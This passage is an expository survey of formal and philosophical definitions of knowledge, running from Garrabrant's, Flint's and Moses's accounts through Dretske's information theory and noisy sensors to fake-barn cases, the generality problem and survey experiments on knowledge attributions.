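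The strangest result is that, under Garrabrant's definition, an agent with a choice of actions can't know which one it takes. Suppose it could do a in every environment or b in every environment. If it knew its action, it could follow the policy "do b wherever I do a, and do a everywhere else", which contradicts itself. Under Moses's definition, by contrast, a process knows whether it is performing an action if its local state settles whether it performs it. The two definitions can disagree here because the agent's policy affects this fact, which places a further constraint on P. Moses's definition suits an agent that has already decided, while Garrabrant's suits one that is still deciding. Someone who has decided to have tea knows that she will have it, but it is odd to say that she already knows this while she is still deciding. Garrabrant was partly trying to explain the intuition that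 if you know what you will do, you have already decided.

In the later paper *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), an agent observes an event only if its choice can't affect whether the event happens. Its choice must also have no effect on anything it cares about when the event doesn't happen. For example, a predictor might put money in a transparent box or leave it empty, depending on what it expects the agent to do. The agent can see into the box, but by this definition it doesn't observe what is inside, because its choice affects whether the money is there.

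*Cartesian Frames* also starts from options, representing a decision as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state of the environment. For example, a driver can take the seaside road, worth 1 to her in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, or the highway, always worth 5. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) defines observing a fact in this framework. For any two options, the agent must have a third that follows one of them if the fact holds and the other if it doesn't. If the driver could observe whether it was sunny, she could take the seaside road in sun and the highway otherwise. This would be worth 5 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, never less than either road.

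All these definitions depend on what an agent *could* do, and Garrabrant admits he is confused about what this means. In reply to comments on *Knowledge is Freedom*, he suggests that the environments in E are those the agent can't rule out. But suppose the night is mild and the gardener is certain there is frost. Every environment in E is then frosty, so making her policy conditional on frost changes nothing, and she counts as knowing whether there is frost. If only truths can be known, E has to include the actual environment, even if the agent has ruled it out.

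Garrabrant accepts the confusion because he thinks decisions should come before knowledge, or at least alongside it. For example, in a world where magic works only for people who believe they can do it, one should believe it because of what the belief would achieve, even if there is no evidence for it beforehand.

### Binding performance to one world

Flint wanted a physical test for whether an object was gaining knowledge. He considered defining knowledge as whatever makes effective, goal-directed action possible. In one of his examples, a computer has to send a message to a satellite but has only enough power to transmit once. At first it has a fair chance of eventually finding the satellite wherever it is. As it collects radio signals, it settles on one position. By the time it is about to transmit, it will succeed if the satellite is there and fail otherwise.

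The computer has therefore become *less* able to cope with different positions of the satellite. Similarly, a person who learns to use a search engine gets better at finding food, housing and health care in most circumstances, but she would do worse than before in a world where search engines gave false answers. Flint suggests that knowledge ties an agent's performance to particular ways the world might be. If the knowledge is accurate, the agent performs best in the actual world.

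Flint also proposes a way to measure an agent's knowledge of its environment, which is to move the agent suddenly into many similar environments and compare its performance in each with how it would have done had it started there. The more the sudden move hurts its performance, the more it knew about the original environment. For example, suppose a go-kart uses a camera to plan for each turn, and we instantly replace a right turn with a left one just as the kart enters it. The kart has already begun to steer right, so it takes the left turn worse than if it had approached it normally. Another kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. Replacing the turn makes no difference to this kart, because it never prepares for turns.

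The scores in this table are invented, with 10 for a perfect turn. The last kart isn't one of Flint's examples.

| Kart | Left turn, approached normally | Left turn, suddenly replacing a right turn | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with a camera | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Drives until it hits a wall | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Plans with a camera that reverses left and right | 2 | 8 | −6 |

The kart with the reversed camera has prepared for a left turn, so it does well when one suddenly appears. Its negative loss shows that it was wrong about the original turn. The test's strength is that it distinguishes being prepared for the actual world from being prepared for a different one.

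The test is worse at separating knowledge from other kinds of adaptation. A dog that has grown a thick coat during a Norwegian winter will do worse if it is suddenly moved to Egypt than if it had always lived there. By Flint's measure, the dog has knowledge of the climate, and some of that knowledge is in its coat. The result also depends on which environments we use. If a kart is prepared for solid walls and every track in the test has them, the test will not reveal that preparation.

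The strict definition gives a different result if such sudden moves are possible. The kart with the working camera would then sometimes be in the same state just before a left turn as just before a right one, so its state would not carry the information that the turn is to the right. By the strict definition, the kart can know about the turn only if R contains no runs where somebody swaps the track, but Flint's test measures the kart's knowledge by creating such a run.

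Flint's idea that knowledge makes an agent less flexible is compatible with Garrabrant's idea that it gives the agent more freedom, because they consider the agent at different times. Garrabrant considers all the policies an agent could follow before it sees which environment it is in. A kart with a camera has more of these than a kart without one, because it can prepare for right and left turns differently. Flint considers the same kart after it has seen the turn and begun to steer, when it has committed to one of its options.

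For Flint, knowledge has to affect what the agent actually does in the task we measure, although the sudden move can be hypothetical. If a kart that drives into walls also records everything its sensors detect, its loss is still zero. If a ship sinks before anyone reads the map on board, the map doesn't affect any performance either, but Flint finds it strange to deny that the map is knowledge, so he doesn't regard his definition as complete.

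## Whether the tie between state and fact may have exceptions

Lamp B, the greenhouse lamp that never missed a frost, gave one false alarm in 100 nights. When it is on, the probability of frost is 20 in 21, or about 0.95. Under both the strict definition from computer science and Dretske's, that one false alarm means that nobody can know there is frost by relying on the lamp. Few instruments do much better, so one might want a definition that requires a probability of only 0.95, or 0.9.

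### The case for a probability of 1

Dretske argued against setting the required probability anywhere below 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 probable that the air is freezing and 0.91 probable that it is damp would carry both pieces of information. But if the two claims are independent given the signal, the probability that the air is both freezing and damp is only 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.83, so the signal would not carry the information that it is both. Dretske found this unacceptable. The strict definition avoids the problem, because if two facts each hold at every point where a machine is in its present state, both hold at every such point.

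Lower thresholds also cause trouble when information is passed on several times. According to Dretske's xerox principle, a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. Suppose a frost warning travels down a line of villages. Each village independently has a 95% chance of repeating the warning correctly, and none corrects an earlier mistake. The chance that the warning is still right is about 0.90 after two steps, 0.86 after three and 0.49 after 14. With a threshold of 0.9, each village's message carries the information about what the village before it said, but after three steps the message no longer carries the information about frost. Dretske thought it absurd that information could be lost along a chain when no single step lost it.

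A lower threshold is also hard to place. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that the ball is red before you see it, so 0.94 is too low. No number of extra red balls seems to be enough. With 999 red balls and one white one, you still don't know the color, and you know it only when there are no white balls left. The difficulty therefore seems to differ from the vagueness of "tall", which has no exact boundary even though some people are tall.

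A lottery with a million tickets illustrates the same point on a larger scale. Each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. If that were enough for knowledge, someone could know before the draw that each of the 999,999 losing tickets would lose, just by believing it of each one. Dretske's definition implies that this person would not know it of any ticket, because each still has a small chance of winning.

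However, the lottery and the bag show only that a high probability is not sufficient for knowledge, not that a probability of 1 is necessary. Dretske's later paper returns to the employees who send their employer a memo naming the person they have chosen for an unpleasant task. Suppose a memo with Herman's name on it makes it 99% probable that they chose Herman. Many people would say that the employer can know this from the memo, and that denying it even at 99.99% would be close to skepticism. Yet if someone draws a ball from 99 black ones and one white one, most people would deny that you know it is black before you look. The probability is 99% in both cases, so it can't explain why people judge them differently.

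A likely explanation is that the memo depends on whom the employees chose. If they had chosen Nancy, the memo would probably have had her name on it, but if the ball had been white, your evidence about it would have been the same. On tracking theories, this difference is why people do not know they will lose a lottery, and the explanation does not require a probability of 1. The arguments from conjunctions and chains remain, since they do not depend on reactions to lotteries.

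### Noisy instruments

In *Probability and information* (1983), the philosopher Patrick Suppes accepted the conclusions of both arguments. That two likely claims can be less likely together than either is alone is an ordinary fact about probability, and people are rightly more skeptical of a conclusion that depends on many pieces of evidence. Copying also introduces errors, which people expect and allow for. Suppes thought that information decays as it travels and that Dretske should have said so.

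This seems right about long lists. A gardener may be confident of each of the 100 entries in her frost diary and still expect to find a mistake somewhere. If each entry independently has a 0.99 probability of being correct, the probability that they are all correct is about 0.37. But if we apply the reply to knowledge, the gardener may know each entry without knowing that the whole diary is correct, even if she has put all the entries together in her mind. Anyone who sets a threshold below 1 has to accept this or add another condition.

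Suppes mainly objected that Dretske's condition holds only in an idealized world. Barry Loewer had illustrated the condition with a Geiger counter whose click makes it certain that a source has emitted an alpha ray. Suppes called the example artificial, because every real counter misses some particles and gives some false alarms. But only the false alarms matter for Dretske's definition, because a counter that misses half the rays can still click only for real ones, just as lamp A stays off during some frosts but never comes on without one.

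Measurements of continuous quantities are a more serious problem. Dretske had written that nobody hesitates to say a boiler attendant knows the pressure when he looks at the gauge. Suppes answered that the theory of measurement error, dating from the 18th century, contradicts this. If a gauge always reads two units too high, an engineer can find the cause and correct it. But after she has corrected every such error, repeated readings still vary for reasons nobody can identify. Suppes concluded that the attendant could know at most what the gauge reads, and he doubted even that.

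One could answer that the attendant knows only that the pressure is within a certain range of the reading. But on the usual mathematical model of random error, no finite range has a probability of 1 of containing the pressure. If the errors have a standard deviation of one unit, the pressure is within three units of the reading about 99.7% of the time, and a wider range only brings that figure closer to 100%.

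Dretske's own defense was to hold certain background conditions fixed, such as the strength of the gauge's spring, and to set the probability that they fail at zero. This accounts for broken springs, but not obviously for the variation Suppes had in mind, which occurs among readings even when the spring works perfectly.

Suppes's everyday examples are less damaging. He imagines calling his lawyer, who is on vacation. The lawyer's office doesn't know where he is but has information about his travel plans, from which Suppes concludes that he is almost certainly on the East Coast. This is a normal use of the word "information", but nobody in the example claims to know where the lawyer is. Dretske could allow information to come in degrees and still require a probability of 1 for knowledge. The boiler attendant is the harder case. Suppes keeps the strict standard there and denies that the attendant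 knows the pressure. Someone who thinks the attendant does know it needs a definition of knowledge that tolerates exceptions, which Suppes doesn't offer.

### One sensor and the whole machine

Engineers have had to work with noise, whatever they think about knowledge. In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (1998) let an agent keep probabilistic beliefs about the world because its sensors and the parts it acts with are both subject to error. Rosenschein had defined a machine's information in terms of what is certain given its state. He then worked with a visiting student, Michal Irani, on a version in which the state only has to make a fact probable.

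They met a difficulty that the original theory doesn't have. In that theory, engineers can design the parts of a machine separately, because the whole machine carries whatever each part carries. With probabilities, the whole machine may not carry what a part carries. Suppose the greenhouse machine has one wire for temperature and another for humidity, and the gardener records the following over 1,000 nights.

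| What the machine registers | Nights | Nights with frost | Probability of frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |
| Cold and damp | 180 | 179 | 0.99 |
| Cold and dry | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |

Frost is very likely given only that the temperature wire registers cold. But when the other wire also registers dry air, frost is very unlikely given the state of the whole machine. A heater that runs whenever the temperature wire's state alone makes the probability of frost at least 0.9 would run on all 20 cold, dry nights, even though the whole machine's state on each of those nights was good evidence that there was no frost.

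This is because adding a part narrows the set of points the machine could be at. A fact that holds at every point still holds at those that remain, but if a fact holds at only 90% of the points, those that remain may come mostly from the other 10%.

Rosenschein and Irani's solution, as Rosenschein and Kaelbling describe it, uses *stable probabilities*. The designer states limits on how probable a fact is, given partial information about the machine's state. To remain correct in the finished machine, a limit must hold whatever the other parts register. In the table, the temperature wire alone supports a minimum probability of frost of only 0.05, because that is the worst case. The two wires together support a minimum of 0.99, as long as no other part of the machine could lower it.

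Limits of this kind can be combined safely. Suppose that when one wire is on, the probability that the air is freezing is at least 0.9, and when another is on, the probability that it is damp is at least 0.9, whatever else the machine registers. When both wires are on, each condition fails with a probability of at most 0.1, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.2. The probability of frost is therefore at least 0.8, even if the two conditions are not independent. Combining the limits loses some certainty, as Dretske pointed out, but the designer knows how much. Rosenschein and Irani built a prototype tool that assembled circuits from probabilistic descriptions in this piecemeal way.

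The drawback is that a good sensor can make the other sensors' guarantees worthless. If the gardener adds a perfect frost detector, on some nights the temperature wire will register cold while the detector shows no frost. The wire's guaranteed minimum is then zero, even though the wire works as well as before.

### What an agent must believe when it acts

Moses proved that if a process performs an action only when some condition holds, it knows that the condition holds whenever it performs the action. In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, Zamir and Moses (2020) ask how much of this result still holds if the condition only has to hold with high probability.

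In their main example, Alice and Bob want to fire at the same time, but each message between them has a 10% chance of getting lost. When Alice has the order to fire, she sends Bob two messages, and he fires if he receives at least one. Both get lost with probability 0.01, so he fires with probability 0.99. Before the time to fire, Bob replies "Yes" or "No" to tell Alice whether he will fire, but this reply can get lost too. Alice fires in any case.

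| What Alice receives | How often | Probability that Bob fires, given what she received |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.100 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

Zamir and Moses call the number in the last column Alice's *degree of belief*. It is simply the probability of the condition given her local state, whatever she may feel about it. Nine times in a thousand, she fires although it is certain that Bob will not. But her average degree of belief when she fires is

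0.891 × 1 + 0.100 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99

which is exactly the probability that Bob fires when she does. Zamir and Moses prove that this is no coincidence. For an agent i, an action α and a condition φ,

P(φ holds when i performs α, given that i performs α) = i's average degree of belief in φ when it performs α.

The theorem has four assumptions:

- There are finitely many possible runs, and each has a definite probability.
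- Every agent always knows what time it is.
- The agent performs the action at most once in a run, and in at least one run it does perform it. Actions that it can repeat are covered if we count "the third time it fires" as an action of its own.
- Given the agent's local state, whether φ holds is independent of whether the agent performs the action.

The last assumption is true whenever the local state determines what the agent does, or whenever φ depends only on what has happened up to that moment. It can fail when an agent acts at random. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide between two actions, and let φ be the fact that it is performing the first. φ is certain to hold whenever the agent performs the first action, but given the agent's state before the toss, the probability of φ is one half.

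The proof takes the runs in which the agent acts and groups them by the agent's local state at the time. Within each group, the proportion of runs in which φ holds equals the agent's degree of belief in φ. This follows from the definition of degree of belief and the independence assumption. Averaging over the groups gives the overall proportion.

If the condition must hold with a probability of 1, the agent's average degree of belief has to be 1. No degree can be higher than that, so the agent must be certain every time, which is the original theorem again. If the required probability is below 1, the agent can satisfy the requirement even if its degree of belief almost never reaches that level. For a requirement of 0.95, its degree of belief could be 0.9495 on 99% of occasions and 1 on the rest, which averages just over 0.95. But its degree of belief must reach a slightly lower threshold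 most of the time. If the condition has to hold with a probability of 0.99, for example, the agent's average doubt can be at most 0.01. If its doubt were more than 0.1 on more than 10% of the occasions when it acts, the average would exceed 0.01. So its degree of belief is at least 0.9 on at least 90% of those occasions. Zamir and Moses describe such an agent as one that *probably approximately knows* the condition.

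Designers can also use the theorem to improve a system. If Alice doesn't fire whenever she receives "No", the probability that Bob fires when she fires rises from 0.99 to about 0.999.

This has limits as a theory of knowledge. Because it constrains only an average, an agent can meet it and still sometimes act while certain that the action will fail, which is unacceptable for some purposes. A judge, for example, may convict only if she strongly believes that this particular defendant is guilty, however good her record in other cases. A strong degree of belief in this sense is also just a high probability. Someone who tears up a lottery ticket before the draw has a degree of belief of 0.999999 that it will lose, so she "approximately knows" it, and Dretske's objection to calling that knowledge still applies. The theorem does show that a system that has to act on noisy evidence must come close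 to meeting the strict condition most of the time if it is to be right nearly every time.

### How a state can be wrong

The strict condition also rules out error, because a state that occurs only when p holds can never be wrong about p. But people and animals are often wrong. A theory that explains what a state is about by what it is tied to therefore has to explain how the state can still be about frost when there isn't any.

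Suppose lamp B gave its false alarm because somebody had left a bag of ice on the sensor. We would naturally say that the lamp signaled frost and was wrong, but we could equally well say that it signaled "frost or ice on the sensor", since it comes on only when there is one or the other, and that it was right. Every mistake can be redescribed this way. If a person sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse", we can say that her thought was about horses or cows on dark nights, and that it was true. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because each apparent error adds another "or" to what the state is about.

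Lowering the required probability to 0.95 doesn't solve the problem. On most nights, the lit lamp can then carry the information that there is frost, even if it once comes on without frost. But when the lamp is lit, the probability that there is either frost or ice on the sensor is 1, so the lamp is more closely tied to that disjunction than to frost, and the probabilities give no reason to interpret it as indicating frost alone.

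Dretske's first answer was that the strict tie between state and fact has to hold only while a person is learning a concept, so mistakes are possible afterward. He compares a belief to a patch of blue ink on a map. The ink means that there is water at a certain place, even if the mapmaker made a mistake, because the function of blue ink on maps is to carry that information. Brain states can acquire such a function without anyone assigning it, through the lessons in which a child learns a concept. If a child who has learned to recognize birds later sees an airplane and says "bird", her belief is false because the airplane has triggered a state that developed to carry information about birds.

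Fodor objected that this answer relies only on what happened to come up in the lessons. If an airplane had flown over, the child would have said "bird" then too, so even in training the state was tied to birds or airplanes. Replying that the teacher would have corrected her brings in a teacher who wants the child to pick out birds and not airplanes, and the teacher's own thoughts about birds are the kind of thing the theory was supposed to explain. Fodor also doubted that there is a principled line between the period of learning a concept and the period of using it, since people go on receiving corrections all their lives. The answer also doesn't help with innate concepts, which Dretske wanted to allow.

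In his 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*, Dretske turned from learning to functions in general. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating p even when it occurs without p, in which case it misrepresents. The only-when condition then describes what the state is *supposed* to do rather than what it always does.

However, functions can be unclear, as in a case Dretske discussed. Certain bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, they swim toward magnetic north, which takes them down and away from the surface water, where the oxygen would kill them. If somebody holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. Their magnets have misrepresented something if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the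 direction of the magnetic field. Natural selection favored magnets that did both, so evolution alone doesn't seem to settle which description is right.

Dretske accepted that such simple organisms don't clearly misrepresent anything. For a clear case, he required a creature that can recognize the same thing by different signs and learn new ones. Suppose an animal avoids a poisonous plant by its smell, then also learns to recognize its leaves. The signs that trigger the animal's internal state change over time while the plant remains the same, which is a reason to say the state is about the plant and not about any particular smell or shape. A critic could still say the state is about every sign the animal might ever learn to use, but this list has no definite end, and its members share only their connection with the plant.

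This answer lets Dretske allow for false beliefs while keeping a strict standard for knowledge. A belief's content comes from the function of that kind of state, and a state can fail to perform its function on a particular occasion. Whether the belief is knowledge depends on whether information caused it on that occasion, and he still required that information to give the fact a probability of 1.

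### Belief as knowledge under an assumption

Moses and the computer scientist Yoav Shoham explained error without mentioning functions. Most philosophers have defined knowledge as belief that meets further conditions. Moses and Shoham (1993), in *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge*, reverse the order and define belief as knowledge relative to an assumption. "Defeasible" means that new information can overturn it. They offer several related definitions, and the basic idea is easy to write down in the notation for what a machine knows. If A is the assumption, a machine believes p when

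K(A → p)

A system believes p relative to an assumption A when it knows that if A is true, then p is true. Let A be the assumption that there is no ice on the sensor. Whenever lamp B is on and there is no ice on the sensor, there is frost, so the lit lamp knows in the strict sense that if there is no ice on the sensor, there is frost. It therefore believes, relative to A, that there is frost. On the night when somebody leaves a bag of ice on the sensor, both A and this belief are false.

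The formula needs a safeguard for cases where the machine knows that the assumption A is false. If the machine had a second sensor that detected the ice, it would know that A was false. It would then know every statement of the form "if A, then p", since a false statement implies anything, and so it would believe both that there was frost and that there wasn't. One remedy is to add that a machine has beliefs relative to A only while it doesn't know that A is false.

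The definition fits the disjunction problem well. "If there is no ice on the sensor, there is frost" is logically equivalent to "there is frost or there is ice on the sensor". So the lit lamp knows Fodor's disjunction, and the mistaken belief in frost comes from adding the assumption that there is no ice. But logic alone doesn't determine which assumption to add. If we assume instead that there is no frost, the same lamp in the same state believes that there is ice on its sensor. The assumption determines what the lamp believes, as function does in Dretske's theory. For a machine, both can come from the designer, since the person who designed the lamp to detect frost took it for granted that nobody would put ice on it. For an animal, we would again need something like learning or evolution to determine the assumption.

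If the assumption is true, so is the belief, but the belief may still not be knowledge. The lit lamp either knows that there is frost or only believes it, depending on whether the designer excludes nights with ice on the sensor from R.

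## Which possibilities count, and who decides

Whether lamp B knows there is frost depends on which nights R contains. Every other theory that ties a state to a fact also depends on which possibilities count.

| Theory | Possibilities that count |
|---|---|
| Strict definition | Every run in the model, R |
| Dretske's information | Every situation that fits the background conditions and what the receiver already knows |
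| Nozick's sensitivity | The situations most like the actual one in which p is false |
| Sosa's safety | Nearby situations in which the person believes p |
| Roush's thresholds | Whichever occasions we use to calculate the probabilities |

Halpern and Moses identify a distributed system with the set of its possible runs, R. Two engineers who make different assumptions about the same computers and cables are formally describing different systems. For example, a time-out lets a computer know that its neighbor has crashed if R excludes longer delays, but not if R contains a run in which the neighbor is healthy and its message is late.

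Adding runs can remove knowledge about the world but never create it. If p holds at every point in the larger set where the machine is in its present state, it also holds at those of them that belong to the smaller set. (Facts about knowledge itself are an exception, because a machine in a larger R may come to know that it doesn't know p.)

The definition gives absurd results if R contains too few or too many histories. Suppose R contains only the actual history, and the lamp has a clock that shows the date and time. The lamp is then never in the same state twice, so it knows every truth about the present moment, including the score in a distant football match. If R instead contains every history we can describe without contradiction, including those with broken wires or different laws of physics, the lamp knows hardly anything except its own state. A useful R has to lie between these extremes.

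### Channel conditions and relevant alternatives

The position of a voltmeter's pointer depends on both the voltage and the stiffness of a spring. A lower voltage with a weaker spring could move the pointer to the same place. If that possibility counted, the meter would never carry information about the voltage. Dretske therefore treated the spring as part of the channel through which the information flows. His *channel conditions* are existing conditions that the signal depends on but that generate no new information for the receiver. He didn't require the receiver to have checked them, as long as there was no genuine possibility that they were different.

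Dretske compared knowing to being empty. A warehouse with one forgotten crate in it isn't empty, but dust and air don't count. Similarly, he thought that knowing p requires excluding all the *relevant* alternatives to p, and only those. This let him demand a probability of 1 and still allow people to know things from ordinary instruments.

Dretske illustrated relevance with a birdwatcher who sees a Gadwall duck on a pond in Wisconsin and recognizes its markings. A Siberian grebe would look just the same on the water, and an ornithologist nearby is looking for evidence that some of these grebes have migrated to the Midwest. If they have, the birdwatcher might well have been looking at one, and he doesn't seem to know that his bird is a Gadwall. If there are none within thousands of miles, he does seem to know. On Dretske's view, whether he knows can therefore depend on whether the grebes have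 migrated, even though he has never heard of them.

### One barn and nine façades

Alvin Goldman published a similar case in 1976. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn in good light, and believes it is a barn. He is right, but the area is full of façades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he happens to be looking at the only real one. Most philosophers who have written about the case deny that Henry knows it is a barn.

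*Dretske's Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases*, a blog article from The Informational Turn, uses one barn and nine façades, so something that looks like a barn has a 1 in 10 chance of being one. But this figure depends on where we draw the boundary of the area. The table adds some real barns farther away and assumes Henry is equally likely to be looking at any of the buildings.

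| Area we count | Barns | Façades | Probability of a barn, given the look of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field in front of Henry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| This stretch of road | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| The county | 91 | 9 | 0.91 |
| The state | 9,991 | 9 | 0.9991 |

The light that reaches Henry's eyes is the same in every row. By Dretske's standard, he knows only if we count just the field and allow that it might have been empty. If it could not have been empty, the barn was certain before he looked, and looking added no information. With a threshold of 0.95, he would know if we counted just the field or the whole state, but not if we counted the road or the county. His earlier knowledge matters too. If he had a map that marked all nine façades, he could exclude them, and the probability would be 1 for the road as well.

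The argument for counting the road is that Henry could easily have looked at a façade a minute earlier and been wrong, so his belief isn't safe. But someone could reply that this barn has stood there for a century and nobody was ever going to replace it with a façade, so Henry couldn't easily have been wrong about it, even though he could have been about another building. William Lycan is among the few philosophers who have argued that Henry does know. Tamar Gendler and John Hawthorne concluded in 2005 that our concept of knowledge "never offered any stable negative verdict" about the original case.

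### The generality problem

Process reliabilism, which requires that a belief come from a process that usually produces true beliefs, has the same difficulty. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman described it in 1998 with the example of a man who looks out of his window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree outside. His process could be described as using his eyes, classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, or forming a belief on a particular afternoon. Each description picks out a different kind of process, with its own rate of success. Conee and Feldman called the problem of choosing among them the *generality problem*.

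The gardener's records show how much the choice of possibilities matters. On a frosty night, she sees that lamp B is on and believes there is frost. Suppose this is the only frost that week, and on another night that week somebody leaves a bag of ice on the sensor.

| What kind of process is it? | Correct | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Believing what either lamp indicates | 197 of 200 | 0.985 |
| Believing that there is frost because lamp B is on | 20 of 21 | 0.95 |
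| The same, on nights without ice on the sensor | 20 of 20 | 1 |
| The same, during the week of the bag of ice | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |

All four descriptions fit her belief tonight. If we narrow the description until it fits only this belief, the process it describes has a reliability of 1 when the belief is true and 0 when it is false. Every true belief then comes from a perfectly reliable process. Conee and Feldman asked for a principled way to choose a description that gives sensible results and stays true to reliabilism.

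One reply uses psychology to identify the procedure that the person's mind actually follows. James Beebe developed this in 2004 by taking all the beliefs that the same procedure produces and dividing them until no further factor affects how likely they are to be true. But Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that this division ends only when each group contains only true beliefs or only false ones, which brings back the problem of the narrowest description.

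Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the relevant process is believing p on the basis of the particular evidence the person has. He argued that every theory of justified belief has to explain what it is to base a belief on evidence, so reliabilists may use the idea too. This seems to be the best of the replies, but it makes reliabilism depend on the notion of evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, part of reliabilism's appeal is that it explains reliability without unexplained notions of that kind. The reply also doesn't settle Henry's case. We can agree that he believes there is a barn because he sees what looks like one and still not know whether to test that process along the road or throughout the state.

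Others appeal to how people talk. Martin Jönsson reported in 2013 that people tend to agree on how to describe the way someone formed a belief, and suggested that reliabilists use those descriptions. Mark Heller argued in 1995 that the context of the person making the judgment determines which belief-forming process is relevant, just as context determines how tall someone must be to count as "tall". If either is right, whether a belief is reliable depends partly on the people who describe it.

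### The designer's model

For an engineer, the simplest answer is that the designer fixes the possibilities by choosing R. This makes the question precise without making knowledge a matter of opinion, because once R is fixed, anybody can check whether a state occurs only when p holds. But the answer depends on R as well as on the state and the fact. Asking whether the lamp knows that there is frost without specifying R is like asking how fast a train is moving without saying relative to what.

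The designer's choice can also be wrong. If she leaves out nights with ice on the sensor and such a night occurs, the actual run is not in R. The proof that machines know only truths covers only the points in R, so it doesn't apply to that night. An engineer who trusts the model will conclude from the light that the lamp knows there is frost, even though there isn't any. We can at least require that R contain the actual history, but many sets meet that requirement.

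### The laws and the actual conditions

Someone who wants knowledge to be a relation between only the system and the world can say that a possibility counts if the laws of nature allow it and it fits the actual conditions. The birdwatcher's case supports this view, because it seems to matter where the grebes are, not whether anyone has thought of them.

What a system knows on this account depends on which actual conditions we hold fixed. If we hold none fixed, a broken wire always counts as a possibility, and the lamp knows nothing about frost. If the laws are deterministic and we hold fixed everything about some earlier moment, only one history is possible, and the lamp again knows about the football. Holding fixed only what is stable, such as the wire, doesn't solve the problem, because Henry's barn is just as stable. If we hold the barn fixed, it is already certain before he looks that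 there is a barn, so he can't learn it by looking.

Our asking about the barn is a sensible reason to treat the wire, but not the barn, as background. But that reason comes from our question. The laws and the conditions determine what would happen if the wire broke, but not whether we should count that possibility.

### The interests of whoever ascribes the knowledge

*Contextualists* accept this and let the standard depend on who says that someone knows. Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, names Stewart Cohen, Keith DeRose and David Lewis as the leading defenders of this view. Suppose Henry's wife, wondering whether he can tell a barn from a silo, says he knows he saw a barn. An inspector who is counting the façades says he doesn't know. A contextualist can hold that both are right, because they are excluding different possibilities.

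Dretske objected that on this view we can apparently take away someone's knowledge just by asking whether he can exclude some far-fetched possibility. He thought that if skepticism is false, it should be false in the philosophy classroom as well as in the grocery store. Contextualists can answer that the question changes only what the word "knows" requires, so Henry's relation to the barn stays the same and what his wife said was still true.

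On that answer, everything except the choice of standard is still objective. It is still a fact that Henry's evidence rules out a silo but not a façade. But then there is no single relation of knowing for two speakers to disagree about. Dretske wanted to avoid this by having only the knower's circumstances determine which possibilities count, but that leaves open which circumstances matter.

### What people say about the façades

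Philosophers often use Henry's case as evidence about which possibilities count, so it matters whether other people share their reaction. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues (2014), in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, asked people on the streets of New Brunswick, New Jersey, and in New York City parks about a version with houses. A tornado has destroyed most of the buildings in an area, and the townspeople have put up façades to keep attracting tourists. Gerald drives through with his son, points at a real house and says "That's a house."

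Some participants rated whether Gerald knows that he saw a house, from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows"). Others read the same story but rated whether he knows that he saw a cow, since there are no fake cows in it. Of the 234 participants, 169 answered the comprehension questions correctly. These are their average ratings:

| | Cow | House |
|---|---|---|
| Gerald hasn't passed any façades yet | 5.05 | 4.11 |
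| Gerald has passed many façades | 5.19 | 4.51 |

The façades made people less willing to say that Gerald knows, but average ratings stayed above the midpoint of 3. Passing many façades made no significant difference. Participants over 30 gave the house an average rating of 3.64, compared with 4.89 among younger participants.

This difference between age groups did not replicate. In *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021) gave the version with many façades to American participants online, most of whom also saw a picture of the scene. Of the 348 who passed the comprehension questions, 65.8% said that Gerald knows he saw a house, and the figure was the same above and below the median age of 35.

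But some of these people may not have been thinking about façades. Bergenholtz and colleagues also asked 225 participants whether Gerald knows that he saw *more than one* real house, a claim that was meant to be false. Sixty-six (29.3%) said yes. They may think that whatever seems true to Gerald counts as knowledge, or they may have answered from his point of view. Without them, the rest divide almost evenly, with 85 saying that he knows he saw a house and 74 saying that he doesn't. This makes the survey much weaker evidence that ordinary people ignore the façades.

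Experiments with other fakes also gave mixed results. In four studies, Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015), *Knowledge and Luck*, found that luck strongly affects people's judgments about knowledge when it changes the explanation of why a belief is true. But when a person recognized a real thing that could easily have been a lookalike, those judgments didn't differ significantly from judgments about an ordinary case of knowledge. Hall and colleagues (2024), *Registered Replication Report*, tested the same story and two others in a large multinational study and found that participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases.

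### Knowledge from an unreliable ability

John Turri has also questioned whether knowledge has to be reliable. One of his arguments in *Unreliable Knowledge* is that people can achieve things through abilities that usually fail. Hockey players fail to score on about 90% of their attempts, but many of their goals are still due to skill. If knowing is an achievement too, he argues, it can come from an ability that is usually wrong. A reliabilist can accept this about hockey but deny that knowing is like scoring a goal, because we rely on what people know in a way that we don't rely on a player's next shot.

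Turri's *A New Paradigm for Epistemology* tested the idea in nine online experiments with 1,262 participants. In one, a man named Alvin has a very unreliable memory. His wife asks him to stop at the dry cleaners on his way home, and he does. When asked whether Alvin "knows" or "only thinks" that he should stop, 86% chose "knows", compared with 88% when his memory was very reliable. Those who said the forgetful Alvin knows mostly agreed that his memory was unreliable.

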